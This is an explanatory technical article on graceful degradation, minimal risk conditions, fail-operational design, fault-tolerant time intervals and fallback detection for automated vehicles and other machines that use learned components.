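# Graceful Degradation, Minimal Risk Conditions and Fail-Operational Design for Systems with Machine-Learned Components

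## Safe states and the ways a system can fail

Graceful degradation is a machine's ability to keep working at a reduced level after a part fails or its surroundings become too difficult for it to handle. Some machines can stop instead, but they need an acceptable place and way to do so. Engineers of automated vehicles call the end point a minimal risk condition. Other machines must keep working at full capability despite the fault, which engineers call fail-operational behavior. These ideas are older than machine learning, but they have become harder to apply because many machines now depend on learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data. A neural network that detects pedestrians is one example. Most of the published work concerns automated driving, but the same choice arises for aircraft, drones, walking robots and industrial machines.

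Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 110 km/h, about 30 meters per second, in the middle lane of a highway when its main lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, stops working. The lidar was one of the sensors supplying raw measurements to the perception software, which turns them into a list of objects and a picture of the road. Planning software then predicts what other road users will do and picks a path and a speed. Control software converts the path into steering and braking commands, which the actuators (steering motors, brakes, drive) carry out.

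Learned components are used mostly in perception, where networks find and label objects, and increasingly in planning. Controllers and actuators are usually conventionally engineered. Some developers instead train one end-to-end network to do most of these tasks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. Losing the lidar would impair them in the same way, but an engineer would find it harder to tell which ones were affected.

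### Faults, failures and safe states

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) uses the definitions of fault and failure from ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics. A fault is an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". A failure is the end of an intended behavior because a fault has taken effect. For example, a cracked solder joint inside a lidar is a fault, and the lidar fails when the joint opens and the measurements stop. The failed lidar is then a fault in the perception system, which fails only if the remaining sensors cannot compensate.

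Safety, in the same vocabulary, is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Only injury to people counts as harm. A system is therefore unsafe when its risk exceeds the level society accepts. This is an engineer's view, and Stolte and colleagues note that a lawyer might demand zero risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) criticizes a German ordinance for coming close to that demand, since even a risk-minimal state leaves some risk.

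A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not it is moving. A car with no faults can be in a safe state while driving at 110 km/h. Whether a car with a failed lidar is in a safe state depends on what it can still detect and what it does next.

### The minimal risk condition

Most of the terms for what the car does next come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work, such as highways in fair weather or a military base by daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a failure stops the ADS from driving reliably, or when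 the car leaves the ODD, a fallback is needed. At Level 3 a human must be ready to provide it, while at Level 4 the ADS must do so itself.

The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the "stable, stopped condition" to which the fallback may bring the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) describes the minimal risk maneuver (MRM) as the automated response by which an ADS reaches an MRC. The United Nations' 2026 rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the drafters expected the vehicle to stop fully with the parking brake on, whether in the lane, on the shoulder, beyond an exit or in the nearest parking spot.

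Which kind of stop counts as a minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and what has gone wrong. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately. Neither example settles what a car should do if its forward lidar is damaged while it is in the middle lane at highway speed.

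Standards have differed on whether an MRC is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, discussed below, equated the two. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, defined a safe state as an operating mode that is reasonably safe, and an MRC as a condition that only reduces the risk of a crash. ISO has since withdrawn that report and replaced it with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025).

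The separation is the better reading. An MRC is wherever the safety mechanisms take the vehicle, and the risk there may still lie above the threshold. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, put it as the state with the least risk for the current situation, which on a bad stretch of road can still be a lot. (Whether a stopped vehicle is acceptably safe is a large question of its own.)

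The phrase "for the current situation" is also ambiguous about whether the situation includes damage to the ADS itself. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith illustrated this in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), using a case similar to the dead lidar. A Level 4 car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in its lane. Smith calls this the *attainable* MRC, the best the car can do given everything that is wrong with it. The *expected* MRC is the best stop that the road and the rest of the vehicle would allow with a working ADS, which here is on the shoulder. If a driveshaft had snapped in heavy traffic instead, no human or automated driver could have reached the shoulder, and the two MRCs would be the same.

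Smith has a good reason for wanting both terms. If an MRC is whatever the ADS can manage, then an ADS that can only ever stop in its own lane always achieves its MRC. Its limitations would qualify it as Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. Smith admits that using both terms requires someone to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and it is unclear which side a brake actuator falls on. The line is easier to draw for learned perception. A blind or mistaken detector is a defect of the ADS, so a resulting stop in the lane falls short of the expected MRC even if it was the best stop available.

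A stop can also be too crude to count as an MRM. Brettin and colleagues argue that a maneuver that ignores the surroundings may happen to end in an MRC, "but so can any other maneuver". SAE International uses a different term, failure mitigation strategy, when a catastrophe has incapacitated the ADS and the vehicle's other systems bring it to a controlled stop along its path.

### Five classes of behavior under fault

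Engineers have used terms like "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely to describe how a system responds to faults. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found that many publications used the terms without defining them, and that the definitions in others conflicted. Some definitions require a fail-operational system to keep its full function and continue normal operation after a fault, while others require it to abort normal operation and keep just enough function to reach a defined state, usually a stop. A supplier and a carmaker could therefore sign a contract for a "fail-operational" brake while expecting it to behave differently after a fault.

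Their remedy is a scheme that sorts behavior by four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system is in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well it provides it. Let F be the set of all distinct faults that can occur in the system. A fault combination f is any subset of F, and the empty set ∅ stands for a system with no fault at all. The safe-state and function criteria combine into one quantity, the operability o(f):

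- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state while providing its specified function;
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state while not providing that function;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

The value −1 covers a system that has gone dead at a dangerous moment, and equally one that is still working but dangerously.

A steering system's function is to steer, and its performance is how far, how forcefully and how quickly it does so. Nominal performance, pₙₒₘ, is the performance expected of the fault-free system. Available performance, pₐ(f), is the performance left under the fault combination f. The five classes follow.

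| Class | Fault present? | Operability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | o(∅) = 1 | pₐ(∅) ≥ pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-operational | Yes | o(f) = 1 | pₐ(f) ≥ pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | o(f) = 1 | pₐ(f) < pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-safe | Yes | o(f) = 0 | Function not provided |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | o(f) = −1 | Does not matter |

A combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. It is also a degraded mode, meaning a defined way of operating with reduced ability.

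Stolte and colleagues deliberately leave out the common term "fail-silent", which describes a component that gives either correct output or none. They doubt that a system can have no output, because silence on a line that should always be active also carries information. The term is still useful for describing components. The dead lidar was fail-silent, but it would not have been if it had kept reporting an empty road.

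### A worked example: steering by wire

A steer-by-wire system has no mechanical column linking the steering wheel to the road wheels. A control unit computes the torque needed and divides it between two motors, A and B, which both push on the same steering rack. The example is from Stolte and colleagues, but the figures are invented. In this example, the car may need any torque between −10 and +10 newton-meters (Nm), with negative values steering left and positive values right. That range is the system's nominal performance. The control unit is assumed to keep working throughout.

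Motor A develops a fault, and a built-in mechanism makes it torque-free, so it neither steers nor resists steering. For this fault, motor A is fail-safe, with operability 0, provided that the rest of the system can tolerate its loss, which depends on motor B.

If each motor can deliver ±10 Nm, motor B alone covers the whole required range. The steering system as a whole is fail-operational, and the planning software above it need not even know. (With both motors healthy the system could have produced ±20 Nm, so nominal performance is what the job requires, which may be less than the maximum.)

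If each motor can deliver only ±6 Nm, the two together reach ±12 Nm and meet the requirement. With motor B alone, the steering still works but delivers only 6 of the required 10 Nm. If that is enough to drive safely, perhaps with gentler curves, the system is fail-degraded, and the planner must stay within the new limit. If motor B could deliver only 1 Nm, too little to keep the car on the road, operability would fall to −1 and the system would be fail-unsafe.

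So the same fail-safe motor can be part of a fail-operational, fail-degraded or fail-unsafe steering system, depending on what the component it is paired with can do. The many patterns of redundant design build on this basic principle.

If motor A instead jams at its full 10 Nm to the right, and the mechanism that should make it torque-free has also failed, motor B's ±10 Nm can at best cancel that torque. The combined torque then ranges from 0 to +20 Nm. The same hardware is now fail-unsafe, because the car can no longer steer left.

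For this reason, a class applies only to a stated fault combination. Calling a steering system "fail-operational" is incomplete unless the fault combination is also given. Engineers often fill this gap by tacitly assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. Without that assumption, 20 distinct faults give 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations instead of 20 single-fault cases. Certifying a class for the whole system would require knowing all the combinations, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

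### The same scheme for a whole car

The scheme also applies one level higher, to the car with the failed lidar. Stolte and colleagues apply it to a Level 4 ADS with a separate emergency system called Safe Halt, developed in the German research project UNICAR*agil*. The normal driving software perceives, plans and outputs a trajectory. It also outputs an emergency path that ends in an MRC, with a maximum speed for each point. Safe Halt uses this path and adjusts the speed to avoid obstacles detected by an independent system that monitors the corridor ahead. A selector monitors the health of the subsystems and passes one of the two trajectories to the vehicle's motion control.

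Performance at this level means which trips the car can offer and how well it can make them, for instance in travel time and comfort. If, after losing the lidar, the car's remaining sensors support every trip at full quality, the ADS is fail-operational. If the car can still drive but must refuse some trips or make them more slowly, the ADS is fail-degraded. If no trip is possible but the normal software can still bring the car to an MRC, the ADS is fail-safe, with operability 0.

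In the last case, the normal software has lost so much that it cannot even stop the car safely, so its own operability is −1. Safe Halt takes over, follows the emergency path and stops the car. The ADS as a whole still scores 0, which makes its response fail-safe even though the normal software failed unsafely. This result depends on two conditions. The selector must be fail-operational, since both routes to a stop go through it, and the MRC at the end of the path must be a safe state. Stolte and colleagues assume a proof of the second condition and say that providing one needs further research.

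### Wrong with nothing broken

The scheme covers only problems that start with a fault, but a learned component can go wrong without one. For example, the same car, with its lidar working, approaches an overturned truck whose roof fills the lane. Such scenes hardly occurred in the training data, and the detection network detects no obstacle. The hardware is intact and the software runs exactly as its developers built it, so the fault combination is the empty set. The scheme therefore classifies the car as "operational", with o(∅) = 1, even though it is driving toward the truck at 110 km/h.

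Stolte and colleagues explicitly presume that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state, that its specification is sufficient and that its designers have fully considered the limits of the technology. They leave extending the scheme beyond those assumptions to future work. They also treat faults as discrete and distinguishable, but concede that this may not be practicable in real complex systems. Treating faults as discrete seems especially hard to justify for a neural network, because its accuracy may fall slightly in drizzle and slightly more at dusk without any single step being the fault.

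Standards bodies distinguish two kinds of safety. Functional safety deals with malfunctions. Its general standard across industries is IEC 61508, while ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The overturned truck falls under the second kind, the safety of the intended functionality. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. It lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to varied sensor input, and unexpected decisions as example causes, and describes these as particularly relevant to machine learning. A table in the published edition has a separate row for functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. The corresponding table in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021),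 the draft sent out for voting, had no such row.

In these documents, a functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a shortfall in performance. For example, the specification has a gap if it omits an uncommon road sign and the system therefore cannot handle it. A triggering condition, such as encountering that sign, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behavior. With a learned component, it is often hard to tell which kind of insufficiency is present, because the training data partly serve as the specification. If a network misses an overturned truck, the developers may have failed to specify overturned trucks, or the network may have failed to detect something they did specify.

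These insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, as ISO acknowledges, but they have a separate standard because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against deviations from it. A spare part helps with such deviations, but it does little when the network misses the truck, because a second copy of the same network with the same sensor data would miss it too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels at once. The remedies for an insufficiency are mostly applied outside the drive itself: changing the function or the sensor requirements, restricting where the function may operate, testing it against many scenarios, and monitoring incidents in the field.

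Definitions of fallback are also split in this way. SAE International ties fallback to a system failure or an exit from the ODD, as does FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a glossary funded by the European Union. But a system that meets an overturned truck on a dry highway at noon may have neither failed nor left its ODD. The definition in ISO's 2021 draft is wider and includes the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behavior. Kröger and Brettin reached a similar conclusion from practice when they sorted nearly 30 reasons for an MRM. Driving failures and ODD limits did not cover them all, so they added a category for the unexpected. It includes foreseen hazards that exceed the values designers assumed, and combinations of events that nobody imagined.

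The wider wording is right for learned components, but it is harder to satisfy than the narrow one because the car can respond only to an insufficiency that an onboard system has detected. A failed lidar is easy to detect because its data stop. The network's failure to recognize the truck is harder to detect because its output still arrives on time and in the correct format, possibly with high confidence.

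## When a machine may simply stop and when it must keep working

The right response to a broken sensor cable depends on the machine. A press can stop immediately, a car has to brake for several seconds first, and an airliner has to land. Designers choose the response for each function in advance. They consider whether the machine can reach a safe state without that function, how long this takes, and what has to keep working until then. They also consider whether a person or another system can take over, and the consequences of an unnecessary stop. If the machine can reach a safe state quickly without the function, the function can be fail-safe. Otherwise, at least part of it has to keep working after the fault, at full or reduced performance.

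### Cutting the power

An industrial press is the easy case because the danger comes from its movement, which needs power. If the wiring breaks in the light curtain, a row of beams guarding the opening, the controller releases the clutch and a brake clamps the shaft, stopping the ram. A spring applies the brake, so it works without electricity or software.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until they have brought the machine to a standstill, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power but leaves the power on afterward. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

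A category 1 stop, which uses the motors to halt the machine before cutting their power, is useful for a robot arm swinging a heavy part. If the power is cut while the arm is at full speed, the brakes clamp and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas its motors can stop it along that path. But this controlled stop depends on the same drives and controller that may have just failed. Designers can guard against this with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped.

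Failures of a learned component are easier to handle in an industrial cell because the robot arm can stop safely. If a network that detects people near the arm stops delivering output, the controller can assume that someone is there and stop the arm. It is harder to handle a network that wrongly reports an empty cell, because nothing triggers the stop.

Even when a machine can safely stop, stopping interrupts production. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety*, a white paper from the German electrical industry association, describes "degraded operation", in which a machine keeps performing a safety function after the control system detects a fault in it. Production can then continue in certain fault scenarios without neglecting employees' safety. The owner of a production line may badly want this, even though the machine can always reach a safe state within a fraction of a second.

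### The time a fault allows

A car moving at 30 meters per second does not stop immediately when its computers are switched off. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) state in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* that a system must keep operating after a failure whenever deactivating it cannot immediately bring about a safe state. They call any such system fail-operational, even if its backup does less than the original. By the stricter definition used here, many of these systems are only fail-degraded.

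With partial automation, the driver supervises all the time, so the automated steering may shut off when it fails and leave the driver to steer. Without that supervision, the same steering motor needs a backup.

The answer can also differ between parts of one car. Schmid and colleagues analyzed a BMW driving system that was already in road testing. It had two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering, but only the main channel could drive the wheels. The drive unit needed no backup because its silence is safe. A car without propulsion rolls on, and can still steer and brake. (A railroad crossing would be an awkward exception.)

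ISO 26262 puts a number on "immediately", the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI). *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) describes it as the time from the occurrence of a fault to the violation of a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement such as "the car must not leave its planned path and collide". The interval assumes that no safety mechanism acts. To prevent the violation, the system has to satisfy

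detection time + reaction time < FTTI.

Schmid and colleagues allow 200 milliseconds for activating a working backup, during which a car at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) gives 160 milliseconds as an example for a braking system, which must cover both detecting the fault and handing control to the standby computer.

There is less agreement on how to determine these figures. The 2019 process paper notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but that the standard gives very little guidance on how to do so. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) proposes measuring the interval. Engineers inject a fault into a test vehicle or a simulation and time how long the vehicle takes to cross a threshold that marks the start of the hazardous event. They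 set a threshold for each applicable combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and effect. The driving situation matters because a loss of steering torque may be harmless for seconds on a straight, empty road but may put the car in the next lane almost at once on a bend.

A car at highway speed cannot come to rest within 200 milliseconds. ISO 26262 therefore allows a phase called emergency operation, which starts with the system's reaction to the fault and during which a backup keeps the car safe until it reaches a safe state. The length of this phase, the emergency operation time interval, must not exceed the emergency operation tolerance time interval, which is the longest the phase may last without unreasonable risk. Part 10 of the standard, ISO (2018), explains the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and the tolerance interval together, and has a separate chapter of guidance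 for functions whose availability is itself a safety requirement.

Suppose the highway car's lidar fails. Diagnostics detect the failure after 60 milliseconds and the backup has control after 150, within the 200-millisecond budget. The backup brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, and the car stops 10 seconds and 150 meters later. During those 10 seconds, the car still has to steer, brake and perceive the road.

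Both intervals begin with a fault. That definition fits a failed lidar better than a network that overlooks an overturned truck, because the time available then depends on the car's speed and its distance from the truck. A car traveling at 30 meters per second and braking hard, at 6 meters per second squared, needs 75 meters to stop. If the truck is 100 meters ahead, another part of the system must detect the network's error within the first 25 meters, or about 0.8 seconds.

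### Why a modest backup can be enough for ten seconds

How long emergency operation may last depends largely on how likely the backup is to fail as well. ISO 26262 assumes an exponential distribution of failures, as Schmid (2021) explains in a thesis on the same BMW architecture. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability that a component has failed by time t is

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is very nearly λt when the result is small.

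Suppose a backup has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours on average. Ten seconds is 1/360 of an hour, so the chance of losing the backup during a 10-second stop is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3.6 million. If the car drives on for an hour, the chance is about one in 10,000. The right-hand column below is based on the added assumption that the main channel fails at the same rate and that the two fail independently.

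| Time spent on the backup | Chance that the backup fails in that time | Rate of losing both channels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| 1 hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

ISO 26262 grades functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. According to *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019), level D permits at most 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. Driving on the backup for an hour would use up that whole allowance on double failures alone, while the 10-second stop would use less than 0.3% of it. If the designers reserve 1% of the allowance for double failures, the car may drive on the backup for up to 36 seconds.

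A machine that stops soon after a fault can rely on a simple backup, because the backup only has to work briefly. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours would be far too unreliable as the only steering system of a driverless car, but it is good enough to steer the car through a 10-second stop.

Slowing down also lowers the ASIL required for the driving that follows. An ASIL depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well people could control it. Schmid rates normal automated driving at D because no driver can be relied on to intervene, the faults matter in everyday driving and a crash at full speed is severe. A crash does less harm once the car has slowed, so following the planned path on the backup needs only level B. The thesis requires level D for the deceleration, whereas the paper by Schmid and colleagues assigns it B. The stricter rating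 makes more sense, since everything that follows relies on the car having slowed down.

That architecture also depends on a driver, whom the car asks to take over after a fault. If the driver doesn't, the car makes a final emergency stop. Schmid assigns this stop no integrity level, reasoning that the backup lasts long enough for a takeover to be very likely. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the emergency stop has to be trustworthy.

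The figures in the table also assume that the backup is working when the car first needs it. A backup can fail without anyone noticing, which is called a latent fault. If the car tests its backup only once every 10 hours, the chance that the backup has already failed at a random moment is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is about 1,800 times the chance that it fails during the 10-second stop, so testing the backup more often reduces the risk far more than shortening the stop by a few seconds.

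Independence between the channels matters even more. If 1% of main-channel failures also disable the backup, perhaps through a shared power supply, the car loses both channels at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a hundred times the level D allowance, and stopping faster does not reduce it. Learned components are prone to these common-cause failures. A constant hourly failure rate is a reasonable model for hardware that wears out, but a network's mistakes depend on the scene, and fog that causes the main channel's network to fail will still be there while the backup stops the car.

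The argument for a quick stop has another limit, which is that a system can fail without first entering a degraded state. Working with BMW, Ghadhab and colleagues modeled several vehicle architectures as fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into a system failure. One design had a full-featured driving path and a simpler safety path that ran in duplicate on two processor cores. They assumed 10⁻⁴ transient and 10⁻⁵ permanent faults per hour in the driving computers, but warned that these rates need not reflect reality. The system had about a 1% chance of failing over a lifetime of 10,000 hours, and nearly all of that came from failures that never passed through a degraded state. The chance of entering a degraded state and then failing within an hour of driving in it was about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

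This is partly because the model required all four actuators to work. At the assumed 10⁻⁷ failures per hour each, the actuators alone contribute about 0.4 percentage points, and faults that the safety mechanisms miss add more. In such a design, limiting the degraded drive to 10 seconds instead of an hour hardly changes the total, so better fault detection and fewer single points of failure should be funded first. The time limit does matter for the much weaker backup described in the table. Neither calculation includes errors made by the network itself, as Ghadhab and colleagues assumed that functions such as perception have no systematic faults.

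### Machines that cannot stop where they are

An airliner cannot stop in flight. During most of an automatic approach, its safe alternative to landing is to go around, which means climbing away to gain time. Aviation therefore distinguishes two kinds of automatic landing system. After a failure in a fail-passive system, the aircraft stays in trim and close to its path, but the automation can no longer land it. The pilot takes over and normally goes around. If part of a fail-operational system fails below a set altitude called the alert height, the remaining channels complete the landing. If it fails above that height, the crew can still break off the approach.

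In fog, a pilot can take over from a fail-passive system to climb, but cannot land by hand on a runway that is invisible. Below the alert height, continuing on the remaining channels becomes the better option. At 140 knots on a normal 3-degree descent, an aircraft descends the last 100 feet in about 8 seconds, so the remaining channels have to work for roughly as long as the backup in a stopping car, plus the time to slow down on the runway. These landing systems usually follow radio beams, which fog does not disrupt. In a car that relies on cameras, fog may impair the main perception and its backup together.

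A small drone can't simply stop in flight either, because it falls if its power is cut and can hover only while its battery lasts. Its safe state is on the ground and away from people, and without a runway it has to find somewhere to land. Over unfamiliar terrain, it may rely on a neural network that labels each part of a downward-facing camera's image as grass, road, roof or person. The network can still guide the landing if the battery is failing, but if the network may be faulty, the drone needs an option that doesn't depend on it, such as a parachute or a landing site that the operator surveyed before the flight. The surveyed site may be out of range, and the wind determines where a parachute comes down.

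A fault in flight can also damage perception. Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, controlled the position of a four-rotor drone after one rotor had failed completely, using only onboard sensors. With three rotors, the drone could not stop itself from spinning, and it turned at more than 20 radians (over three revolutions) per second. The spin blurred the images it used to estimate its own motion. The researchers compared an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and found that the event camera worked better, especially in low light. The experiment did not involve choosing a landing site, but a network that had learned to choose one from steady images would probably struggle with images from a spinning drone, even though the network itself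 had not failed.

The emergency stop button on a two-legged robot can itself create a hazard. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. ISO (2025) listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, still some way from publication.

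A legged robot with its center of mass 0.9 meters up takes 0.4 seconds to reach the floor in free fall, and limp legs would slow it only a little, so anyone standing next to it has almost no time to step away. In a better stop, which resembles category 1, the robot crouches or sits down under power before its motors switch off. But crouching requires working joints, balance sensors and a controller. If the learned controller that keeps the robot upright has failed, a separate one has to perform the crouch.

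The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where a fence or a minimum distance can also keep people clear of a falling robot. Cutting the power can then be acceptable again, because a fall may damage an expensive machine without injuring anyone. The same robot in someone's kitchen would need a different solution, because people could be close enough for it to fall on them.

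### What stopping and carrying on cost

Even when a machine can stop safely, its designers must decide whether it should also be able to keep working after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, examined this choice in a synthetic model of a Level 4 car with 18 components, including eight sensors. After each simulated fault, the car had to retain enough sensing to the front, rear, left and right. The researchers removed the sensors one at a time. The removals caused 292 additional failures to meet the sensing requirements when the car had to be able to keep driving in a degraded mode after any of the five types of sensing fault, and 73 when it only had to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC).

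A reduction was bound to happen because Ferreira and Fallahi required perception to retain 70% of its reference performance for degraded driving but only 50% for a stop. The size of the drop depends on invented inputs. A more telling result is that even the car with all its sensors failed six of the sensing checks when it had to keep driving. The worst failure was in measuring relative speed ahead after a radar failure in urban fog. The car passed once camera, lidar and radar failures led to a stop instead.

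In the same model, partly merging the rear lidar's function into the front lidar and removing the rear unit saved 5.5% of lifetime cost, provided that four of the five types of sensing fault ended the trip. Ferreira and Fallahi acknowledge that this figure excludes the cost of interrupted trips, recovery, towing and vehicles out of service. A full assessment would also have to include the new hazard that a stopped car can create for others.

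Making a machine keep working after a fault adds risk as well as expense, because the mechanism that decides which channel is in control can fail too. In the BMW system, small state machines spread across several control units make this decision together. Schmid and colleagues checked the logic by model checking, in which software searches the possible states of a system for violations of its requirements. They found failures that, by their account, other analyses would have missed. They also required that the automation never switch itself off unnecessarily, and rated that goal at level D, because doing so at highway speed is as dangerous as a real failure.

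A machine can keep working after a fault without being fully duplicated. According to a bookseller's summary, the key finding of *Fail-Operational Automotive Systems* is that fail-operational systems in cars seldom need full redundancy. The single drive unit in the BMW system fits that finding.

A rough break-even calculation shows when it is worth equipping a car to finish its trip after a fault rather than only to stop. The extra equipment pays for itself only if it costs less than r × L × c, where r is the rate of faults that would otherwise force a stop, L is the car's operating life, and c is the full cost of one stop, including towing and downtime. With one such fault per 10,000 hours and a life of 10,000 hours, the equipment would prevent one stop on average, so it must cost less than a single stop. If only hardware faults are counted, the equipment is hard to justify for an ordinary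 car, but easier to justify for a truck with a perishable load.

False alarms can change whether it is acceptable for a machine to simply stop. If the software that monitors a learned detector wrongly triggers a stop once every 100 hours, a car driven for 10,000 hours over its life will stop 100 times with nothing wrong. A spare lidar would not prevent these stops, but a more accurate monitor would, and so might a degraded mode that lets the car slow down while it checks whether the alarm is real.

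## Detecting that the system should fall back

A vehicle can start a fallback only after it detects a reason to. It should fall back both when a lidar stops sending data and when a network fails to detect an overturned truck, but a detector that reliably catches the lidar failure will miss the network's error.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, devotes subclause 10.2.2 to "detection mechanisms for switching". *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) described the arrangement when the document was still a draft. Designers pair the learned component with a backup that uses no AI and may perform worse. A detection method switches the output to the backup when it finds unsafe conditions. The backup may do nothing where that is safe. Other subclauses cover a supervisor that keeps the system within fixed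 limits, and redundant learned components whose outputs go to a voter.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. A planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, including some on architectures, according to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. In the meantime, developers have to decide for themselves what should switch the system to its fallback.

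### Self-tests and message checks

The simplest detectors check that the hardware works and that data arrive. Their software checks against fixed limits the supply voltages, temperatures, memory test results, and the timestamp and sequence number of each message, then outputs a fault code. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends timestamp and sequence checks for software faults, which often produce missing, stale or empty frames.

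A spinning lidar sends each scan in many small packets, so a monitor that checks for packets can detect within milliseconds that they have stopped arriving. A monitor that waits for complete scans, at ten per second, may need 100 milliseconds or more, which is at least half of the 200 milliseconds allowed for bringing in a backup.

These checks miss bad data that arrive on time and in the right format. A lidar turned two degrees by a knock still sends complete scans, but an object 60 meters ahead appears about 2 meters to the side, which is more than half a lane. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* recommends comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, and using health indicators for each sensor to find worn hardware and the effects of weather. It also provides 94 routines that inject fault symptoms into camera, lidar and radar data, so engineers can measure how often and how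 quickly a monitor reacts to each class of fault.

### Leaving the ODD

An ODD monitor takes in measured conditions such as position, speed, rain and visibility. For automated trucks that drive between freight hubs, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires the system to classify the current value of each ODD parameter correctly and compare it with the permitted conditions. If the conditions fall outside the ODD, the system has to declare an exit and start an MRM.

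Some ODD parameters are easy to measure. For example, a satellite receiver and a map show whether the truck is on a permitted road. Visibility and roadworks are harder to assess because the measurement may come from the same cameras and learned components that drive the truck. If leaving the ODD causes perception to fail, that failure can then prevent the system from detecting that it has left.

According to Brettin and colleagues, a car may still drive normally after an undetected exit even though it can no longer carry out an MRM. If a part then fails, whether the car can stop safely depends on luck.

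Even a perfect ODD monitor would not be enough, because engineers write the ODD for the vehicle, not the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the vehicle's boundaries do not always match the network's. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the gap with a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The network may also fail to learn another sign because of the training settings the developers chose. An ODD monitor could catch only the Chinese sign. It would miss the overturned truck for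 the same reason it would miss the rare European sign.

### Disagreement between channels

A car with several perception channels can compare their outputs. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that did this in a Volkswagen ID.3. One network detected objects in camera images and another in lidar data. The monitor computed a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and discarded every object outside that zone. It then compared the two networks' results for the class, distance and dimensions of the remaining objects. If the differences exceeded thresholds derived from a hazard analysis, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. The safe zone prevents many needless alarms, because cameras and lidars have different ranges and often disagree about objects that do not matter yet.

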